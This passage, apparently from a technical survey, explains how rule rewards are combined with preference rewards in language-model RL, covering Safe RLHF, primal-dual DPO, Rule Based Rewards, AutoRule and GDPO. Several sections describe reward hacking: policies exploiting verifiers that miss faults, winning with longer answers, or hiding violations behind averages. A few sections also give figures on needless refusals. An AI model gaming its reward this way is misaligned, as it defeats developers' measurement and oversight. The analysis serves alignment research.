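This is Bayes' rule, with the preference-trained target as the prior and $p$, the probability that the rule holds given the output, as the likelihood. The result is the distribution over outputs given that the rule holds. Korbak and colleagues argue that all reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is better understood as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

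When the verifier is certain, $p$ is 1 or 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so rejected outputs get zero probability, and accepted ones keep their relative probabilities. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse but may otherwise speak as before. Sampling from the policy and discarding every reply that contains a curse produces the same distribution without further training, but wastes the discarded samples.

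How far such a filter moves the policy depends only on how often the policy's outputs already pass. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the unfiltered one is $\log(1/a)$, where $a$ is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. For the preference-trained policy in the table, $a$ is 26% and the divergence is 1.3. For a rule that only one output in a thousand meets, the divergence is 6.9. Even a strict rule changes the distribution little if the policy already follows it most of the time.

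Under a reward of $\lambda p$, equal increases in $p$ multiply an output's odds by equal factors. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by 1.2. Under a reward of $\beta\log p$, the factors are 10 and 1.1. The logarithmic reward therefore favors increases in $p$ most strongly when a violation is nearly certain. It also makes the target sensitive to whether a very low estimate is 0.01 or 0.0001, a distinction that verifiers may not make reliably.

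With several rules, the developer can add a term $\beta \log p_i$ to the reward for each rule, which multiplies the target distribution by the product of the probabilities $p_i$. This is exact conditioning on all the rules together only if the weight on each term is exactly $\beta$ and, for a given output, compliance with one rule is independent of compliance with the others. Doubling the weight squares every $p_i$, which is stricter than conditioning.

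### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Nothing so far says which $\lambda$ to choose. It works as a price: a violation is worth it, from the policy's point of view, if it earns more than $\lambda$ in extra preference reward. Developers rarely know the right price, but they may know how much violation they will tolerate. They can state that limit and let training find the price:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

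Here $c$ is the *cost*, which is higher for worse violations, and $\tau$ is the limit on its average over prompts and outputs. The standard technique replaces the constraint with a penalty $\lambda(c-\tau)$ and adjusts $\lambda$, now called a *Lagrange multiplier*, until the average just meets the limit. If the preference-trained policy already meets the limit, $\lambda$ is zero. For any $\lambda$, the closed formula with $-c$ in place of $v$ gives the best policy.

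In the table's example, limiting rejected outputs to 5% leads to a $\lambda$ of just under 4. True violations are 8.3%, because the verifier accepts D. With the funny D, $\lambda$ settles near 3.5 and true violations reach 45%, while the verifier still counts 5%. The method enforces the limit on the verifier's count, and the adjustment of $\lambda$ does not reveal how far that count is from the true rate.

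*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this technique to language models. Labellers ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or harmful using a list of 14 kinds of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, with an extra loss term that pushed the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so that a cost limit of zero would separate the two.

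During training, the researchers alternated between PPO updates of the policy and updates of the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k - \tau)$$

where $\bar c_k$ is a running average of the cost and $\alpha$ a step size. When the average cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and when it falls below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0 in the first of three rounds and tightened it to −3 in the other two. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds the figure was 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The later rounds added prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful answers, and each round had new preference data, so the multiplier deserves only part of the credit.

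A separate comparison tested the multiplier more directly. Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, still did worse on both counts than the adaptive method, with GPT-4 as the judge. The closed formula does not predict this, since a fixed weight equal to the final $\lambda$ has the same optimum. The advantage may come from the path that training takes, or from a detail in the implementation. The researchers' formulas divide the combined reward by $1+\lambda$ while the strength of the KL penalty stays at $\beta/2$. Their adaptive method thus aims at

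$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\big(r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)\big)}{\beta\,(1+\lambda)}\right)$$

after normalisation, and the fixed-weight reward, as they write it, has no such division. As $\lambda$ grows here, the influence of the preference reward fades to nothing. In the four-refusal example, that would remove whatever protection or harm the preference reward brings in the case of D.

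### The same limit without a reward model or a cost model

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reach the same target with two trained models. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs to get a policy $\pi_r$. The target for both goals is then $\pi_r$ reweighted by $e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$.

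As in DPO, the formula can run backwards. Solving it for the cost gives an expression in the two policies plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Du and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for the harmlessness pairs. The prompt term cancels, and so does the original reference model, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

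where $y_s$ is the safer output of a pair and $y_u$ the less safe one. This is the DPO loss on safety comparisons, with the helpful model as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as the strength of the KL penalty. A larger $\lambda$ ties the policy less tightly to the helpful model.

The full algorithm alternates between this training step and adjusting $\lambda$. It estimates the average cost by sampling outputs from the current policy and collecting several human judgments of whether each one is safe. If the estimate is above the limit, the algorithm increases $\lambda$.

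Du and colleagues prove a guarantee under these assumptions:

- Some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit (*Slater's condition*). A model that refuses every harmful question would probably do.
- The developer knows a number $\rho$ at least as large as that policy's shortfall in the objective divided by the room it leaves below the limit. The algorithm keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and $2\rho$.
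- People's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model for both helpfulness and harm, and their safety verdicts follow the matching logistic formula.
- The true rewards and costs lie within known bounds.

With high probability, the final policy then falls short of the best possible objective by at most some error, and exceeds the cost limit by at most the same error. One part of this error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, and another shrinks as people judge more outputs. The last part depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the preference pairs represent the outputs that the trained and the optimal policies produce. If the pairs contain nothing like those outputs, the bound is too loose to be useful. A variant that collects new comparisons during training removes the dependence on the original data.

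The theorem is of limited use for certifying that a chatbot is safe. The bound includes the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible outputs, which is astronomically large for text. The theorem covers a policy picked at random from the $K$ rounds and assumes that the model can represent the exact optimum of each step and that training can find it. Du and colleagues also depart from the theory in practice by treating $\rho$ as a setting to tune and, in most runs, fixing $\lambda$ at a value from 1 to 4. Their adaptive version starts from the model trained with $\lambda = 2$ and replaces the human judges with a public cost model from the Safe RLHF project.

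In experiments that also start from Alpaca-7B, the method outperformed every method it was compared with on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the Safe RLHF test set, the final Safe RLHF model did better, though it needs much more memory to train. A reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project did the scoring, so those models' errors affect these results.

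### What an average leaves open

Dai and colleagues first wrote a constraint on every output, but settled for constraining the average cost because they saw no straightforward way to enforce the stricter version with reinforcement learning. Constraining the average allows low-cost outputs to offset unsafe ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two outputs have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is under a limit of zero, but the second output is unsafe.

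Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its outputs were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. They then replaced the cost $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$, so that very safe outputs could no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe outputs fell.

Yes-or-no verdicts prevent an extremely safe output from compensating for an unsafe one, but high acceptance rates on easy prompts can still offset low rates on hard ones. Suppose the preference-trained policy produces accepted outputs 90% of the time on 95 prompts out of 100, and 10% of the time on the other five. A rule reward with $\lambda/\beta = 2$ raises these rates to 98.5% and 45%. The overall acceptance rate is then 95.8%, so the policy meets a limit of 5% violations while breaking the rule more than half the time on the hard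 prompts. If the hard prompts are the requests for malware, the average hides the failures that matter most. Setting separate limits for separate groups of prompts would expose these failures, but it requires one multiplier per group.

Enforcing a limit on every output would require an infinite penalty, because at any finite $\lambda$ the closed formula leaves some probability on every output that the reference model can produce. Nguyen and colleagues, whose penalty becomes a strict constraint only in the limit, found that large penalties made training numerically unstable. Even an infinite penalty would not exclude refusal D, since the verifier does not flag it.

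Other methods aim for stronger guarantees than Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and its method adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. Ideally, the new policy would be no worse than the reference model at any quantile, from its typical outputs to its worst 1%. In practice, they constrain a quantity that adds up the improvements and ignores any quantiles that got worse, so a good score does not prove that the worst outputs improved, though a developer can give the high-cost quantiles more weight. In their tests, the method produced fewer harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts than Safe RLHF and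 remained about as helpful, but this does not guarantee that any particular answer will be harmless.

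## Experiments that add a rule reward to a preference reward model

A preference reward model's scores have no natural scale, so a rule weight that suits one model may be too large or too small for another. Mu and colleagues therefore fitted the weights of their rules, which came from a written safety policy, to the reward model they were about to use. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) instead extracted rules from preference data and weighted them equally. Like Sparrow's developers, both teams then trained a policy on the sum of the rule and preference rewards and compared it with policies trained on a preference reward alone.

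### How Rule Based Rewards work

The safety policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each request one of three response types. A *hard refusal* contains only a brief apology and a statement of inability to help. A *soft refusal*, for people who talk about harming themselves, acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. *Comply* means answering the request, including requests that only sound dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

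An automatic labeller assigns each training prompt a response type, which determines the rules that apply. Human labels agreed with 85% of its "comply" labels, 90% of its "hard refusal" labels and 96% of its "soft refusal" labels. When the label is wrong, the rule reward pushes the policy toward the wrong kind of response, even if every later judgement about the rules is correct.

Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour into 21 yes-or-no statements, called *propositions*, such as "Response contains a short apology." The grader is a language model fine-tuned only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content more precisely. It is given the output and a prompt with instructions and examples. The probability it assigns to the word "yes" is called a *feature*. The researchers labelled 518 outputs by hand and revised the grader's prompts until its answers matched the labels well.

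They also sorted outputs into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". They calculated a probability for each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and normalising, and used these class probabilities as features too. A hard refusal has 20 features, 15 from propositions and five from classes.

To fit the weights, the researchers needed outputs with a known ranking, and they had a model write them. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, they prompted it for one perfect refusal, two with random faults such as judgmental language, and one answer that supplies the forbidden content. About 6,700 prompts with four outputs each made up the fitting data. The total reward is linear in the features $f_i$:

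$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{pref}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i f_i(x,y)$$

The preference reward stays fixed, and the fit adjusts only the weights $w_i$. For every pair in which $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$, it minimises a *hinge loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 + r_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - r_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better output's total reward is at least 1 higher. In the earlier example of four refusals, the judgmental refusal A has a preference reward of 2, and the compliant refusals B and C have 1 and 0. If the only feature is a verdict of "judgmental", a weight of −3 lowers A's total reward to −1, at least 1 below both B and C. The loss is then zero, so there is no reason to make the penalty larger. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the aim as enforcing the safety preferences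 without changing the total reward more than needed.

The 1 in this loss is a margin between total rewards. The formula does not include the policy's probabilities, and fitting ends before the policy's reinforcement learning begins. By contrast, a margin in a loss such as DPO's acts on the policy's implicit rewards throughout training.

No choice of weights can separate D, the sneering refusal that the verifier does not flag, from B and C. The fitting data would probably not reveal this problem, because the researchers kept a synthetic output only if the graders and other filters confirmed that it had the requested trait. They would normally have discarded a judgmental refusal that the grader classified as polite.

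The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. Before any training, the researchers checked how often the total reward ranked a flawed output above the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for requests the model should answer. The preference reward alone did not separate good refusals from bad ones or from forbidden content. The researchers then used PPO to train the policy on the total reward. OpenAI says it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

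### What the human raters found

The main experiment compared three models similar in size to GPT-4. The helpful-only model learned from preference data that contained no unsafe requests. The second also trained on human safety ratings, with the fix that stopped it from refusing everything. The third used a reward that combined the helpful-only reward model with the rule reward, and it also trained on the ideal synthetic outputs before PPO.

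Researchers on the team rated the models' outputs without knowing which model had written them. They labeled 283 of the prompts as deserving an answer and 70 as deserving a hard refusal. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rows above it, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Measure | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rule reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of disallowed content | 93.6% ± 1.3 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 97.3% ± 0.9 |
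| Safe requests not refused | 98.1% ± 0.8 | 84.7% ± 2.2 | 97.0% ± 1.0 |
| F1 | 95.8% ± 0.8 | 91.7% ± 1.3 | 97.1% ± 0.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 75.9% ± 0.8 | 75.6% ± 0.8 | 74.4% ± 0.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 90.9% ± 1.3 | 91.9% ± 1.2 | 90.0% ± 1.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 94.0% ± 1.1 | 94.4% ± 1.0 | 94.1% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.5% ± 2.0 | 39.8% ± 2.0 | 38.8% ± 2.0 |

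The model trained with the rule reward scored 5.4 points higher in F1 than the model trained with human safety data, a difference more than three times its standard error. All of this gain comes from refusing fewer safe requests, since the model with human data produced no disallowed content. The rule-reward model led the helpful-only model by 1.3 points, little more than the standard error of that difference. The differences in capability scores could be due to chance, though the rule-reward model scored 1.5 points lower on MMLU than the helpful-only model.

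F1 probably understates how much the rules improved safety, because the first row also counts outputs to safe requests. On 790 real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 85.7% of the helpful-only model's outputs safe, compared with 95.2% for the rule-trained model and 98.8% for the model with human safety data. A developer who cares much more about preventing forbidden content than about avoiding needless refusals might therefore prefer the human data.

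### What the rule reward added by itself

The main comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule reward, because the rule-trained model also learned from ideal examples. Mu and colleagues separated the two effects in smaller policies, trained with about 0.5% of the compute. The table gives their automated test results, with standard errors of at most 2.3 points. Two column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be swapped for these runs, so the columns here follow the paper's text.

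| Training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Hard refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Ideal examples, no rule reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Ideal examples and rule reward | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Same, without the preference reward on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
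| Human safety data and rule reward | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |

The second and third rows differ only in the rule reward. Adding it removed about half of the remaining disallowed content and increased needless refusals by about two points. Its effect on style was much larger. After learning from the ideal examples, the model gave 56% of its hard refusals in the ideal style. PPO with the helpful-only reward reduced this to zero, while PPO with the rule reward added raised it to 77%.

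Removing the preference reward on safety prompts made little difference, except that the model refused a few more safe requests. However, these tests do not measure how well the answers are written, which the preference reward was meant to improve.

The last two rows show the rule reward correcting an over-cautious reward model. Adding the rule reward cut refusals of safe requests by 16 points, but disallowed content rose by 3 points. In another run, with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, it cut refusals by 10 points and slightly improved safety.

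Fitted weights also did better than simple hand-set ones. The researchers gave the five classes weights from 1 for "ideal" to −1 for "disallowed". Safety was good, but only 2.9% of hard refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, but the model then refused 12.3% of safe requests, compared with 6.3% under the fitted weights.

Larger graders were more accurate, with average accuracy on the propositions rising from 44% to 68%, 75% and 94% across four sizes. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests, while safety stayed about the same. Refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that a very weak grader mostly rewards refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well, whereas with a somewhat better grader the policy learns to refuse less often but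 does not yet learn good style.

Part of the final rise may come from how the policies were tested. The largest grader scored every policy in the automated tests, so only policies trained with that grader were tested by the same model that trained them. Their training would not have penalized any fault that this grader misses, and the tests would not have counted it.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but reply that the test prompts were new, that the tests use plain yes-or-no verdicts without the fitted weights, and that the grader is accurate on hand-labelled outputs. The last point is the weakest, because they had tuned the grader's prompts on those outputs, and none of those outputs came from a policy trained to score well with the grader. Their human evaluation is a better answer, but it covers only the three large models. The evidence for the separate effects of the rule reward,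 the preference reward and grader size comes from the automated tests alone.

### AutoRule: rules from explanations of preferences

OpenAI warns that rules are hard to write for subjective tasks such as producing a good essay. Wang and Xiong designed AutoRule to obtain such rules automatically. They took 256 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with answers ranked by a language model. They showed each pair to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and asked it to explain why the preferred answer was better.

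They kept the reasoning and had the same model turn each chain into rule-like statements that a judge could check objectively. They then used a final request to merge duplicates, which typically shrank the list to 1–2% of its length. The 25 remaining rules include "Strictly adhere to user-specified formats, structures, and output requirements." When a rule favoured one output of a pair, it agreed with the dataset's ranking between 67% and 86% of the time, depending on the rule, with the two rules about brevity agreeing least often.

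During training, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judges whether each output satisfies each rule. A rule that does not apply counts as satisfied. The rule reward is the share of the 25 rules that the output satisfies, multiplied by 10 to match the scale of the preference reward, minus a constant that has no effect under GRPO. Each additional satisfied rule therefore adds 0.4 to the reward.

The researchers sampled only two outputs per prompt. With groups of two, GRPO's normalisation gives the higher-reward output a fixed positive advantage and the other a fixed negative one, however far apart their rewards are. Apart from ties, the rule reward therefore affected training only when it changed which output had the higher total reward.

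All policies started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and used the same preference reward model. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges the tested model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the tested model would win if the answers were equally long.

| Training reward | UltraFeedback wins over the starting model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
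|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward | 75.9% | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Preference reward, settings tuned to limit length | 75.9% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Preference reward and length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| AutoRule | 77.2% | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| AutoRule without the demand for conciseness | 74.6% | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| Same, without multiplying by 10 | 75.7% | 14.5% | 17.8% |

Wang and Xiong report the AlpacaEval result as a relative gain of 28.6%, from 16.8% to 21.6%. They also tested 20 rules extracted from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with human preference labels. On 40 held-out questions, the model trained with these rules scored 7.83 out of 10 on the second turn, compared with 7.38 for GRPO with the preference reward alone. It scored slightly lower on the first turn, at 7.88 compared with 7.98. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

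The table's fifth row casts doubt on how much the rules themselves contributed. AutoRule's verifier marks a rule as satisfied only if the output follows it and does so concisely, so one long-winded answer can fail all 25 rules. Without the concision condition, the length-controlled win rate falls to about the level of the baselines, and the UltraFeedback result falls below them. The raw win rate rises to the highest in the table, which suggests that the policy was winning with longer answers.

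Conciseness alone may not explain the gain either, since the length penalty and the length-limiting settings had much smaller effects. A run with a verifier that checked only for conciseness would show whether the 25 rules matter, but every published ablation either removes the conciseness condition or keeps it together with the rules. In another ablation, the rules were extracted from DeepSeek-R1's final explanations instead of its reasoning. The length-controlled win rate was 19.7%, a two-point difference based on one run of each version.

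The rule reward also slowed training. One pass over the data took 15 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4 hours for GRPO without it.

### Are yes-or-no verdicts harder to exploit?

Wang and Xiong argue that a verifier makes fewer mistakes when it only has to decide whether a rule holds, and that this leaves the policy less to exploit. To test for reward hacking, they trained for two passes over the data instead of one and tracked win rates during training. On UltraFeedback, the policy trained on the plain preference reward and the one with a length penalty both had falling win rates after step 52, while AutoRule did not show this decline. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about five points above every baseline.

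The evidence is thin, since each measurement used 128 prompts, which gives a win rate near 20% a standard error of about 3.5 points. The baseline with length-limiting settings also maintained its performance on UltraFeedback without any rules. It used a lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty, so those changes may prevent the same decline.

The test shows less exploitation of the *preference reward model* when a second reward is present, but it does not compare yes-or-no verdicts with graded ones either. AutoRule's scores on every rule rose during training, but no stronger judge or human checked whether the outputs followed the rules more often. The verifier was also not very consistent. When the researchers repeated its judgments with random sampling, the more common answer came up only 84% of the time on average.

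Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, made the missing comparison in a different setting. Jev is a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO under two versions of the reward for harmful prompts. One was the probability that the response was harmless. The other was 1 if the probability of harm was below one half and 0 otherwise. They then looked for responses that Jev rated safe with high confidence but that a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled unsafe.

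Such responses became rarer when the probability was the reward, falling from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in the main run. With the yes-or-no reward, their share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The original model complied with 28.7% of requests on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. The yes-or-no reward reduced this to 16.3% and 16.7%, and the probability reward reduced it to 4.0% and 15.3%.

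A likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward treats a response just inside the threshold the same as one that is clearly harmless, so the policy gains nothing by moving further past the threshold. The yes-or-no reward also produces more ties. Lee and colleagues found that 92% of groups of eight responses to harmful prompts had identical rewards under the yes-or-no version, compared with 70–75% under the other version. Such groups give GRPO no training signal.

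These results contradict the general claim that yes-or-no verdicts are safer, but they may not apply to AutoRule. AutoRule averages 25 verdicts, which gives 26 possible scores, and the preference reward separates most of the remaining ties. Lee and colleagues used no preference reward model, and they ran the yes-or-no version on only one policy. Their measurements also depend on Qwen3Guard. When two people checked a sample from other runs, they judged as harmful only 13% of the responses that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged.

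Yes-or-no verdicts also make hacking harder to notice. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) points out that a policy can shift its underlying scores around the pass mark without changing any verdict, so a developer who records only passes and failures may see no difference between a run with hacking and one without. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports policies that earned credit for criteria that stronger judges found they had not met.

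### Where the rules come from, and how to weight them

The two experiments test different uses of a rule reward. OpenAI's helpful-only reward model was trained without unsafe requests, so the rules added information that the preference data lacked. AutoRule's rules come from the same dataset used to train its reward model, so they can help only if they capture those preferences more reliably than the reward model does, or fail on different outputs.

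The second idea has some support. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had one language model rank answers in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. The model scored 77.0 with a list of criteria for each prompt, 80.0 with a single judgment of overall quality, and 84.7 with both. Because the model ranked finished answers, the result does not show that combining the two still helps when a policy trains on the combined score.

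Rules extracted from preferences also reflect what the labellers liked. If labellers prefer a warm refusal that calls a malware request reprehensible, AutoRule might extract a rule that favours moral explanations. A developer who wants the model to avoid moral explanations has to write that rule themselves.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows the style of Rule Based Rewards but sets the reward amounts by hand and does not repeat the experiment. A safe answer to a sensitive prompt receives 0.5, and complying adds 1.0, so a needless refusal loses two thirds of the possible reward.

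*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested fitted weights more directly by training a small network to set the weight of each criterion, using a hinge loss modelled on that of Mu and colleagues. The fitted weights ranked answers more accurately than equal weights in nine of ten settings and were 0.19 percentage points less accurate in the tenth. Weights that the benchmark's makers assigned by importance were less accurate than equal weights in four of the ten settings.

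Importance weights can still help in training. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a language model compare criteria two at a time and derived weights from its choices. Reinforcement learning with these weights raised a small model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 41% relative to its starting level, compared with 14% for equal weights. Fitting weights as OpenAI did requires ranked outputs, which can be costly to produce for a new set of rules. Wang and Xiong already had 33,000 ranked pairs they could have used to fit weights this way, but they kept the weights equal.

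## How the two rewards compete during training

The effect of a fixed rule weight changes during training. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from differences in reward between the outputs it samples, and those differences change as the policy does. Early on, some outputs follow the rule and others break it, so the rule reward has a strong influence. Once nearly all of them follow it, the rule reward is almost the same for every output, and most of the learning comes from the preference reward. Until then, how the developer scales the two rewards affects how much training on the rule lowers the preference reward.

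### The gradient of the summed reward

Let $v$ again be the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, and let $p$ be the *compliance rate*, the share of the policy's outputs to a prompt that the verifier accepts. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the gradient of the expected total reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{pref}} + \lambda v\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_{\text{pref}} - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v - p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

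where $\bar r$ is the average preference reward. Accepted outputs make up a share $p$ of the total and each has $v - p = 1 - p$. Rejected outputs make up the remaining $1-p$ and each has $v - p = -p$. The rule term therefore equals

$$\lambda\,p(1-p)\,\big(g_{\text{accepted}} - g_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where $g$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the accepted or the rejected outputs.

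The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the verdict. It is 0.25 when half the outputs comply, 0.09 at 90% compliance and about 0.01 at 99%. It is zero when every output complies, which is harmless, but also when none do, in which case no rule weight can train the policy to comply.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove a related bound in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. For a simplified policy and questions with one correct answer, the gradient of a yes-or-no reward is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$. They also show that GRPO in effect divides this gradient by the reward's standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so with a rule reward alone, the signal fades more slowly as compliance rises. At 99% compliance, it is about ten times as large as it would be without the division.

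### What joint normalisation does to the preference reward

When GRPO trains on a sum of rewards, it divides the sum by the sum's standard deviation within each group. Suppose the preference rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2. Half the outputs comply and $\lambda$ is 1, so the rule reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, their variances add, and the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.25} \approx 0.54$. GRPO now divides the preference reward by 0.54 instead of 0.2, so the preference part of each advantage is 37% as large as it would be without the rule reward.

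| Rule weight | Outputs that comply | Standard deviation of the sum | Preference part, relative to its size alone | Rule part, relative to its size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.54 | 37% | 93% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 0.39 | 52% | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.20 | 100% | no signal |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.32 | 62% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.21 | 97% | 24% |

Halving the rule weight reduces the rule part only from 93% to 78% of its stand-alone size, because a smaller weight also shrinks the standard deviation of the total reward, by which GRPO divides. The rule part's size depends on the ratio of the weighted rule reward's standard deviation to the preference reward's. If a prompt's outputs have nearly equal preference rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a rule weight of 0.1 again gives the rule part 93% of its stand-alone size. The same weight can therefore make the rule part negligible on one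 prompt and dominant on another.

The two rewards may also be correlated. For example, if people like warm refusals that scold the user but the rule penalizes them, the rewards push the policy in opposite directions, and learning the rule can lower the preference reward.

### Two phases

These formulas predict that training with an easy rule has two phases. At first the rule reward dominates, compliance rises quickly, and the preference reward grows slowly or falls. As compliance approaches 100%, more groups contain no violation, and the preference part returns to full size in those groups. If the preference reward favours violations, some will reappear and restore the rule signal, until the two rewards balance at the optimum derived earlier.

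The training curves in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered.

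The match is only partial, because the main reward was correctness rather than human preference. The same early dip also appeared when the researchers normalised the rewards separately, so joint normalisation cannot be the whole cause. Shortening a response is easier than solving a hard problem, and long reasoning often helps the model find the answer, so the two rewards conflict under either method. The formulas also don't predict that, after about 400 steps under GRPO, correctness declined again and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

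### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), keeps one reward's spread from shrinking the other. It first applies GRPO's normalisation to each reward by itself, then adds the results:

$$A_i = \frac{r_{\text{pref},i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{pref}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{pref}})} + w\,\frac{v_i - \mathrm{mean}(v)}{\mathrm{std}(v)}$$

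Unlike $\lambda$, the weight $w$ acts after normalisation. A second normalisation, over all outputs in the training batch, keeps the advantages at a similar size when the developer adds more rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

The GDPO paper argues that joint normalisation loses information. For example, if there are two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards, the first output might earn neither reward. Under joint normalisation, as with AutoRule's groups of two, the second output then gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Under GDPO, earning both gives twice the advantage of earning one.

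Outputs that earn different rewards can also have the same total. Suppose two of four responses are correct but too long, one is short but wrong, and one is both wrong and too long. Their totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct ones 0.42 each and the short one 0.73 before the batch step, because fewer responses were short than correct. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to graded scores from model judges, which they use to train image captioning models. They prove that joint normalisation cannot distinguish outputs with equal totals, whatever scores make up those totals.

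GRPO treats outputs with the same total reward alike, which is a problem only if the developer wants to distinguish between them. If the goal is to maximize the sum of the rewards, those outputs are equally good. GDPO instead gives a reward more weight when it varies little within a group, so the relative weight of rule and preference changes from prompt to prompt.

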